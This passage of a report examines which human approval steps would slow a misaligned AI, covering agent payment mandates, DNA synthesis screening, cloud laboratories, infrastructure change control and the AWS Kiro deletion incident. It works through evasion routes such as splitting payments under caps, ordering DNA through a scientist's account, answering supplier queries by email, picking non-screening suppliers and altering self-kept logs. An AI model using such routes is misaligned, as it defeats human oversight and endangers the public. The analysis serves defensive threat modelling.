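3. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop sends it a signed description of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own digital key.
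5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the price against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the limits and takes the payment.

If the user were present, they would see the basket and sign the closed mandates themselves. The shop receives a signed approval of a particular purchase either way, but when the user is absent, no person has seen what is being bought.

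The design has several strengths. Ordinary program code has to check the limits, so an agent can't persuade it to make an exception, as it might persuade a person, and the code checks the thousandth purchase as strictly as the first. If a shop or payment company can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve it. AP2 also recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows. In a sample transaction in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and thirteen seconds later the agent spends $199.

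The scheme also has weaknesses. The agent writes the limits that the user signs, so a misaligned agent could set looser limits than the task needs, and a user who doesn't read closely might sign them. In one version, the agent's provider signs for the user, and the shop has to trust that the user agreed. AP2 also lets a single company fill every role in the transaction, in which case it would be checking its own agent. And limits cover only what somebody thought to write down. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an advisory from a US law firm, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight which meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A traveller who saw the booking would probably have refused it.

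### Fifty payments of $190

A cap changes what an agent gains by splitting up a purchase. Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies whenever they run low, at up to $200 a time, and sends anything larger to a manager. A misaligned agent wants to spend $9,500 on something the manager wouldn't like. It could ask for the whole amount or make 50 payments of $190. Using the catch rates from earlier, 13.6% for a suspicious request and 2% for one that looks ordinary, the chance that somebody catches it is:

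| How the agent spends $9,500 | Requests a person sees | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | 1 | 14% |
| 50 payments, each needing approval | 50 | 64% |
| 50 payments, each under the cap | 0 | 0% |

When every payment needs approval, splitting a large request into smaller ones gives people more chances to notice it. But if each payment falls under the cap, none of them goes to a person for approval. Somebody might still notice later, when a box arrives or an accountant reads the monthly statement, but by then the agent has what it bought.

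The usual remedy is a second limit on total spending. AP2 has one, called a budget, for mandates that an agent can use repeatedly. With a budget of $2,000 a month, the agent could make ten payments of $190 before the system rejected the eleventh. The agent would then need five months to spend $9,500, which gives people more time to notice.

However, AP2 applies each budget to a single mandate. If 40 employees each signed a mandate like this, agents could spend $76,000 a month in payments of $190 without reaching any limit, and the total could go unnoticed unless somebody added up the spending across mandates. How much agents can spend unnoticed therefore depends much more on the budgets and the number of mandates than on the cap the company advertises to its staff.

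Fraud systems often raise an alarm when many payments arrive close together, such as 50 in quick succession. But Freshfields notes that legitimate agents can produce the same pattern within seconds, and it advises firms to develop systems that distinguish an agent acting within its permissions from a real anomaly. An agent that splits its purchases to stay under a cap is acting within its permissions, so it becomes less likely to trigger an alarm as firms get better at avoiding false ones.

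A price cap also doesn't limit how dangerous a purchase can be. Some orders of biological material cost less than an office chair, and $190 can rent computing capacity or register several websites. A list of permitted suppliers, which AP2 also supports, would do more than a lower cap to stop such purchases, but it would make the agent less useful, because finding new suppliers is part of what people want from it.

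### Who bears the loss?

Whoever would lose money has the strongest reason to keep an approval step. Goodwin thinks US law largely settles whether customers or their banks bear the loss, mostly in the banks' favour. A customer who gives their login details to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what the third party does with them, unless the customer had told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

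The details depend on the kind of payment:

| Payment | Starting point in US law | Who tends to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's account | The law presumes that it was authorised if the consumer gave the agent credentials to pay, even if the agent exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
| Consumer credit card | It counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed | The consumer, or the shop if the dispute succeeds |
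| Company payment order or wire transfer | It binds the company if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | The company |

The last row matters most for the purchases in this section. A payment order can pass every security check and still be unauthorised, as the Bangladesh Bank theft showed, and under this rule the company would normally bear the loss. Its own sign-offs protect it in such cases, so a company that drops them to save on accounts staff also takes on that risk.

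Bank trade groups sound less certain than Goodwin. After a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, CBA, a US banking trade group, concluded that existing consumer protection rules "have an uncertain application" to agents' payments. A witness from the Bank Policy Institute, another trade group, told a congressman that regulators and Congress should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment without authority. Both groups represent banks, which want clear rules and would prefer ones that don't make banks pay. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Goodwin is describing current law, and courts or lawmakers could still treat agents differently.

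Goodwin does regard one kind of dispute as open, that between users and the agent's provider. If the agent exceeded its authority, the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them, and keep records. A company that follows these rules may avoid Visa's penalties, but customers can still sue it.

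Britain may treat consumers more generously. Freshfields suggests that regulators could borrow from the rules on scams in which people are tricked into sending money. Under those rules, the sending bank must usually reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and splits the cost equally with the receiving bank. This is only an analogy, since a mistaken purchase by an agent isn't obviously fraud. If regulators did apply similar rules to agents, banks would have a reason to insist on human confirmation. British data protection law also generally lets people ask for a human review of decisions software alone made about them, although for a payment that review may come after the money has gone.

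Goodwin advises providers to make the user confirm any payment that involves an unusual merchant, an atypical amount, or a new payment method. It also considers whether users should have to read and accept each shop's terms before every purchase. Goodwin says this would reduce the risk of disputes more effectively but make the product less attractive. Competing providers all face this trade-off with every approval step.

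### What the AI AGENT Act would require

In the United States, a proposed law would set duties for AI agents that act for consumers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to the Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The bill mainly aims to increase competition by requiring large online platforms to let people use other companies' agents, on the same terms that apply to the people themselves.

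The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), in its June discussion draft, describes the agents' duties in the most detail, though the wording may differ from the bill as introduced. An agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would need specific permission to pass its authority to another company's agent, and it would have to record its actions in real time. Users could not sign these duties away. Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

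None of these duties requires a person to approve a particular purchase. The draft would let the FTC set narrower permissions where money or safety is at risk, so the agency might add such a requirement later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority.

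The bill would remove one incidental barrier by stopping platforms from excluding agents for commercial reasons, which also keeps out misaligned agents. But agents would come through a separate entrance, as Davis Wright Tremaine puts it, where platforms could impose security conditions and withdraw access. At present, an agent that operates a person's browser can look much like the person. A system that can tell agents from people would make it easier to require human approval for some purchases.

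The bill relies mainly on record-keeping to deal with disputes, but it wouldn't expressly require the different records of a purchase to be connected. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop's records show a valid order, the payment service's show a charge, and the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects them.

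Luitel proposes that each task have its own reference, which every company involved would record. The shop would check the user's signed limits before taking the money, so an instruction not to buy would block the sale. Each company would also keep its own records in a form that reveals later changes. These records matter most if the agent is misaligned, because under the draft the agent keeps the record of its own actions and could alter it, much as the agent in AISI's hacking tests edited its earlier activity.

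## Who still approves laboratory orders?

A biologist who needs a particular gene can order it online. She uploads the sequence, a text file of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes synthetic DNA, and the DNA arrives in the post some days later. A misaligned AI trying to obtain a dangerous pathogen might also need to order DNA, and people on both the buying and selling sides could block the order.

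Up to five people or groups have a say in a university laboratory's order. The lead scientist, who runs the laboratory, approves the spending. A biosafety committee reviews the project for danger to staff and the public. The purchasing office checks the budget and the price. At the supplier, somebody verifies who the customer is, and an expert examines any sequence the company's software flags.

Universities set up the lead scientist's signature and the purchasing office mostly to control spending. The other three exist for safety or to comply with safety rules, but the committee usually approves whole projects, sometimes for years, and may never see an individual order. Routine reagents, such as solvents and common enzymes, often need approval only from the lead scientist and the purchasing office, and many laboratories let junior staff order them without asking. A contract experiment, which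 an outside company carries out for a fee, also involves the contractor's staff, who have to understand the instructions well enough to follow them.

The supplier's checks are meant to stop buyers from making a dangerous pathogen, whether the buyer is a terrorist or an AI. Most of the approvals an AI would meet are only incidental barriers. But the supplier's checks were designed with human customers in mind.

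New American policies are giving some of the other approvers more to do. In July 2026 the government issued a policy on high-risk biological research. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A second policy, in November, limits which suppliers federally funded scientists may buy DNA from, so purchasing offices that used to consider mainly price now have to apply a safety rule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, says that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the November policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers.

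### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match is called a sequence of concern. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that after a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

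*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compared recent rules and guidance from governments and industry and found that they largely agree on how much suppliers should ask customers. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but they need to establish that the customer and the intended use are legitimate only when the order contains a sequence of concern. If screening software finds no such sequence, the order may go through without anyone at the supplier approving it.

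This division of labour makes sense because no expert could read several thousand letters and recognise a toxin, while software can't easily tell whether a laboratory that studies plant diseases has a good reason to order part of a human virus. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in a radio story carried by KBIA that suppliers can automate most of the screening, but near matches take up a highly paid employee's time. She also pointed out that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Suppliers therefore have a growing reason to spend less on expert review.

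Gammack warns that the software's comparison with known threats becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences that resemble nothing in nature. To address this, the United States had planned to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the guidance suppliers needed.

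The customer check establishes that the buyer is a real scientist at a real institution. An AI agent that orders through a real scientist's account, with or without her knowledge, passes this check. The Bangladesh Bank thieves got past SWIFT's authentication the same way. Established customers may also get less attention. Under British guidance, suppliers keep customers' details, refer to those details for repeat orders, and ask for an update every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

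If the software does flag the order, the supplier will ask what the DNA is for. A phone call to the scientist would probably expose an order she knew nothing about, but an agent with access to her email could answer an emailed question itself.

### What was law at the end of 2026?

The United States published the first national screening guidance in 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the guidance was meant to help suppliers comply with two older sets of binding rules, one on who may hold listed pathogens and toxins and the other on what companies may export. The guidance itself was voluntary.

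In 2024 the government tied screening to research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan requiring federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that met certain standards, starting in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the plan within 90 days. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

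*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy's main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

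This policy is much stricter than guidance, but it regulates suppliers only through their federally funded customers. A company that sells only to private laboratories can ignore it. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST may not receive the funding it needs to carry out its duties.

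A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis suppliers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and aimed for a law early in the next Congress. California has considered a similar requirement.

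| Place | Rules on screening DNA orders | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal research money, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody is legally bound by the guidance, which is addressed to all users and suppliers |
| European Union | No harmonised mandatory screening; a proposed law was still under discussion in October 2026 | Nobody, under EU-wide screening rules |

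Customers and suppliers in all three places must still obey separate laws on dangerous pathogens. The EU entry refers to the European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reports that the Act would add biosecurity safeguards, though its main purpose is to help European biotechnology companies grow. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

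An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. As a result, the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out.

Unusually, much of the industry is asking for stricter rules. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories. Gammack, who calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", says manufacturers want a mandate because screening costs money, delays some orders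 and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

### How suppliers did when people tested them

In the best-known early case, a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* says the supplier had not vetted the order adequately. The case did a lot to start the debate about screening, but it is evidence of only one failure at one company.

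*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* describes a more recent test of many more companies. Of 36 suppliers that sent the testers DNA from legally controlled pathogens and toxins, only one asked for third-party evidence that the buyer was authorised.

The count leaves out any suppliers that refused to ship, so it doesn't mean that suppliers catch one bad order in 36. The orders were also legal. Several suppliers told the testers that they had noticed the controlled sequences and sent the DNA anyway, and some said they would lose customers to less cautious firms if they demanded proof of authorisation. The test was part of an argument for tighter regulation, but the suppliers' explanation fits what Gammack, also a supplier, says.

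The companies in these cases had the information they needed to ask a question, but they had commercial reasons not to ask it. Approval fatigue doesn't explain why they didn't ask, and better software would have made no difference. A rule that applied to every supplier might have led them to ask, because no company would then lose a sale by asking.

Surveys make screening look better, but they cover a narrower group. *Screening State of Play*, a study of how suppliers screen in practice, contacted 56 suppliers and other organisations involved in the trade, but only 18 gave full interviews or written answers. Fourteen of these were members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, and another was the consortium itself. Suppliers that don't screen had little reason to take part, so the study can't show how common they are.

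### Laboratories that people operate from a distance

In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions as code over the internet, robots carry them out, and technicians load supplies and repair the machines. In an ordinary laboratory, a colleague at the next bench might ask why someone was growing a particular virus. A technician who loads plates for dozens of customers is less likely to notice a reason to ask.

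AI systems had directed some real experiments before 2025. People's role varied across three projects from 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, described Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for drugs to treat a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, but human researchers did the laboratory work. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a project with the company Red Queen Bio in which its model GPT-5 repeatedly revised a standard procedure for copying DNA. Scientists carried out each version and sent back the results.

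In both projects, a person had to act before any protocol went ahead, much as with an approval step. But these scientists' job was to carry out the protocol, and people following instructions may not consider whether the instructions are wise. The scientists did have the training to recognise a protocol that looked dangerous, and could presumably have refused to carry it out.

The third project removed people from the bench almost entirely. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein cheaply, on 580 plates. A program checked that the robots could run each design, while people handled the reagents and helped improve the protocol. People seem to have approved the aim and the set-up, and left the individual mixtures to the model and the checking program.

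For this project, that was probably reasonable. The protein was harmless, and at two minutes per mixture, a scientist would have needed about 1,200 hours to approve them all. Approving whole plates instead would have taken less than 20 hours in total. A laboratory could keep a human approval step this way without much extra time, provided that the approver could quickly see what was unusual about each plate.

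All three accounts come from organisations with an interest in showing what their AI systems can do. They describe demonstrations, so they don't show how many laboratories now work this way or what commercial cloud laboratories ask of their customers.

An automated laboratory also weakens the approval steps for ordering reagents. The lead scientist and the purchasing office still approve the purchase, but once the reagents are in stock, an AI can combine them in new ways without anyone placing another order. Any check on how the AI uses them then has to come from the laboratory itself.

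The same can happen with DNA itself. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier's expert sees the order. Under the November policy, new machines that federally funded scientists buy must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. This adds an automated check where there might otherwise have been none. But 王 reports Gronvall's concern that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use.

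Funders of biosecurity work may next try to build deliberate barriers at contract and automated laboratories. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announce that their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is starting a programme to secure these laboratories. They also say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

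### The strongest barrier left, or a patchy one?

Ram calls DNA suppliers "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists". They are arguably the strongest human check that a plan involving a pathogen would meet. The supplier's expert works for a different organisation from the customer, doesn't need the project to succeed, and can refuse the order. A misaligned AI that had won over everyone in a laboratory would still have to deal with somebody it had never worked with. Under the November policy, verified screening services will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a refusal will have more serious consequences for the buyer.

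The counterargument is that most of this protection depends on the customer choosing a careful supplier. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screened and that they caught a dangerous order 90% of the time. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, over five times the rate at which Anthropic's testers were caught, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could order from them and never be caught.

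Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. But even a buyer who chose blindly could try another supplier after a refusal. If a refusal had no consequences and the two suppliers decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept the order would be 48%. This is why reporting flagged orders matters, as it did in the arithmetic on resubmitted requests. The calculation uses targets, so the present figures are presumably lower.

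Some people would rather rely on software than on experts, because software checks every sequence equally thoroughly all day, while an expert who sees mostly innocent matches faces the same problem as the radiologists who rarely saw a cancer. The supplier tests didn't compare the two, so they don't show which does better. They do suggest that suppliers don't have to choose entirely between them, since software finds the match and a person then decides whether the customer's explanation is believable. Without the expert, a supplier would have to either refuse every flagged order, which would obstruct vaccine research, or let a program judge the explanations, and an AI could keep trying different explanations on that program.

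Relying on software also makes a shared failure more likely. NIST will maintain the official list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test both screening software and suppliers. This should improve on the present patchwork by bringing careless suppliers up to a common standard. But if every supplier screens in the same way, a sequence that gets past one will probably get past all of them. Human experts at different companies would be less consistent, so one might catch a sequence that another missed.

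The barrier may also weaken as AI improves. Monrad and colleagues, who fund screening work and have long argued for it, write that AI agents' abilities may already make many current screening methods inadequate without further fixes. They are optimistic about those fixes, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped. Gronvall calls screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help even if screening failed to stop an order.

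## Who still approves changes to running infrastructure?

Banks, cloud companies and waterworks all have to alter systems that customers are using at the time. Suppose a bank wants to change the network settings that direct customers to its data centres. The new setting may be one line long, but a mistake in it could take the bank's app and cash machines offline within seconds. Large organisations have traditionally put several steps around changes like this:

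| Step | What happens | Typical delay | What people learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change request | An engineer writes down the change, the reason for it, the risks and how to undo it | Hours | Colleagues can see what the engineer plans to do |
| Change advisory board | Staff from several teams meet to approve or reject requests | Days or weeks | Somebody may know that the change clashes with other work |
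| Maintenance window | Engineers make the change at an agreed quiet time | Days | Staff are watching and can reverse it |
| Operator's confirmation | A control-room operator checks which equipment the screen shows and confirms the command | Seconds | The operator knows what the plant is doing at that moment |
| Two-person action | Two people must each use their own key or login | Seconds or minutes | A second person sees the same situation |

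Change requests, review boards and maintenance windows are mostly used for computer systems, while confirmations and two-person actions are more typical of control rooms. A maintenance window makes unapproved changes easier to spot, but it isn't an approval step, since nobody has to agree again when it opens. For example, if a bank changes its network only on Sunday nights, staff have reason to question a change made on a Tuesday afternoon.

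Most of these steps exist to prevent accidental outages, but they also happen to hinder a misaligned AI, which might want to open a connection to the outside world, switch off monitoring or reserve computing capacity for itself. Requiring two people to act is sometimes meant to block a rogue insider, and it would hinder an AI in much the same way unless the AI held both logins.

### Do advisory boards catch bad changes?

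The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to live systems in 2019. According to its report, *Implementing technology change*, advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none that year.

The boards were probably short of time. The average firm made 35,000 changes that year, including roughly 45 major ones a week. A board that met for two hours a week and saw every major change would have had less than three minutes for each.

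About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Firms send boards the most complicated changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that boards make things worse. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, even though firms rush them through and shorten some of the usual checks. The FCA suggests that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that a new fault may not get its own record when an incident is already open.

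A low rejection rate may also understate a board's effect, because engineers who expect awkward questions may fix or withdraw weak proposals beforehand. The FCA didn't measure this. It found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had fewer incidents than those with newer ones, so formal oversight in general doesn't seem to be the problem.

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud that studies how organisations write and run software. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people for *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) and grouped teams by how often they released changes, how long a change took to go live, how many changes failed and how quickly the team recovered. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to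 be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that this approval reduced the share of changes that failed.

DORA attributes the result partly to the size of releases. If approval takes two weeks, engineers save up their changes and release them together, and a large release has more ways to go wrong. The survey data were consistent with this explanation. The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases did better.

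The survey can't show that boards cause poor performance. It covered each team at only one point in time, and an organisation may set up a board because it keeps having outages. DORA recruited people by asking contacts to pass the survey on, and says the sample is probably limited to organisations already familiar with DevOps, a movement that favours frequent releases and light approvals. Respondents reported their own teams' performance, and Google sells cloud services that support the practices the report recommends. The effect is also easy to exaggerate. Only 12% of teams were in the lowest group, so fewer than a third of the teams with outside approval can have been in it.

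Forrester, a research and advisory company, reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, *The New Change Management*. It reports that good change management was associated with much better availability, meaning that systems were up when customers needed them, but that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. This is also a correlation, but the three sources together are fairly good evidence that boards rarely catch the ordinary mistakes they were set up to catch.

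DORA's *Streamlining change approval* opposes approval by people far from the work, but it still recommends separation of duties, with a colleague on the same team reviewing each change alongside automated tests. It would keep change boards to coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs. The 2019 DORA report also suggests automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Such a limit is meant to control spending, but it would also hinder an AI trying to acquire computing capacity.

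None of these studies looked at sabotage. A board might help against a misaligned AI in a way incident rates don't capture, because it tells people about changes they would otherwise not hear about. An AI agent trying to open an outside connection would have to describe it to network and security staff, or lie to them in writing. But a board with three minutes for each request would probably approve one with a dull description.

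Automated tests also have more to do than they did in 2019. By 2025, 90% of respondents to DORA's survey used AI at work. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes that year's report as saying that AI adoption is "associated with increasing instability", although it had also become positively linked to the amount of software teams deliver. Teams that dropped their approval boards on DORA's advice may therefore be relying on automated tests that now have to deal with more changes and more failures.

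### CrowdStrike's update

Removing slow approvals is much riskier when a change reaches every machine at once. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, so a fault in it can stop the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company released an update meant to collect data on possible new attack methods. CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* (2024) confirms that the update made Windows crash. It crashed more than 8.5 million machines, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way*.

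The CrowdStrike update had passed an automated check by a program called a content validator, which had a bug. The company relied on this program to approve such updates without first trying them on real machines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* says that these rapid updates had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as the company's ordinary software updates.

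A human approver might not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's reasons for going ahead: it had tested the underlying template in March, it trusted the validator, and earlier updates of the same kind had worked. An advisory board would probably have accepted those reasons. The fault involved the 21st field of a data file, which few people would notice in a change request.

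A staged release would have helped more. In a staged release, the supplier sends a change to a few machines and waits to see what happens before continuing. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Software can manage the stages and the waiting, so this part of what an approval step provides is relatively easy to automate.

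The approval steps at CrowdStrike's customers didn't help either. An airline might have had a strict advisory board for its own changes, but this update came from a supplier. The FCA had already found in 2019 that most of the firms it reviewed did not effectively track changes made by outside suppliers. CrowdStrike has since promised customers more control over when they receive such updates. A misaligned AI that could alter a widely used supplier's updates might reach thousands of organisations without any of their boards reviewing the change.

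### Agents that repair live systems

Cloud companies have long automated some repairs, such as restarting a crashed server. Engineers decide in advance which fault triggers which repair. An AI agent can instead read the error logs, form a theory about the cause and choose a repair that nobody specified.

It is hard to establish how often companies let agents change running infrastructure without sign-off, but this reportedly happened in the December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which involved Amazon's coding tool Kiro. The Financial Times reported the incident, citing people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes the rebuttal Amazon published, and *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI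 error’ for incident in December* includes further remarks by the company.

| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A user had set access controls wrongly |
| Effect | A 13-hour interruption to a system customers use | A brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions |
| A second incident | Another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in an outage | Also user error, with no effect on a customer-facing AWS service |
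| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervening | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon's statements accept that AI tools were involved, and the reports don't claim that the access settings were correct. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before its changes go live, but in this case it had the unexpectedly broad permissions of the engineer using it. The agent therefore didn't need the two approvals.

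Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system. But the access settings only allowed the deletion, and Kiro chose to do it. Deleting and rebuilding is a common way to repair a test system, so the choice wasn't absurd. Still, an engineer who knew that customers were using this system would probably have hesitated, or at least asked a colleague.

Both sides' accounts are open to doubt. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never made its internal report public and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. The date of the second incident is uncertain, because The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* places both in December, while The Decoder says only that the second happened "in recent months". Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To check that, outsiders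 would need to know how many changes agents and people each made, and how many of each went wrong.

Neither incident was nearly as serious as the AWS outage of October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Operators can therefore lose control of a cloud system through conventional automation as well as through AI agents.

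A misaligned agent could use the same gap that the Kiro outage exposed, though nothing suggests that Kiro had goals of its own. An agent that inherits a senior engineer's permissions also inherits the engineer's exemptions from approval. Changes to permissions are among the most important for a person to review, because a single bad one can remove many later approval steps. The xz attacker gained a similar advantage under the name Jia Tan, when Lasse Collin gave that account the power to publish new versions.

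### Automatic protection in power and water

Power and water companies stopped requiring human approval for some actions long before AI agents existed. When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay can detect the fault and have a circuit breaker disconnect the line in roughly a tenth of a second, which is less time than an operator would need to read a prompt. Waterworks also use switches that stop a pump when the pressure gets too high.

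People who approve an AI agent in advance know much less about what it will do than people who approve a relay's settings. A relay measures a few quantities and can do one thing, so engineers can test how it responds across the whole range of readings it is likely to meet. The person who chose its settings delegated only very narrow authority to it. An agent that manages a water network might choose among thousands of combinations of pumps and valves, including some that no engineer has considered.

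Fixed protection can also act as a check on an agent. An agent might persuade an operator to exceed a pressure limit, but a pressure switch is designed to trip at its set point whatever the operator has decided. This works only if the agent can't change the switch's settings or falsify its readings. In a plant with good automatic protection, a person's approval may therefore matter more for changes to the protection than for everyday commands to pumps and breakers.

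Human operators still handle many actions that can wait at least a few seconds. To take a power line out of service for repairs, an operator typically selects the breaker on a screen, checks that it is the right one and confirms the command. For riskier work, a second person may have to repeat the instruction aloud or turn a separate key. Binding rules vary by country and industry, and nuclear power has some of the strictest. American regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls.

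### What governments ask of people in control rooms

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because they raise more complicated safety questions. It treats older control logic and some automatic safety systems as a separate type of technology.

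CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". When AI only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. An approval step that engineers set up to prevent accidents would then also be a deliberate barrier to AI mistakes.

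AI that changes the control logic directly is harder to supervise because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. CISA recommends safety thresholds and independent sensors that bring in a person when something looks wrong, which is closer to monitoring than to approving changes. CISA also recommends giving each AI system its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell whether an agent or an operator gave a command.

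Some of the advice would keep AI away from the equipment altogether. CISA says language models are typically used in business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery. It prefers systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to it. A misaligned model in the office could still recommend a harmful change, but an engineer would have to carry it out.

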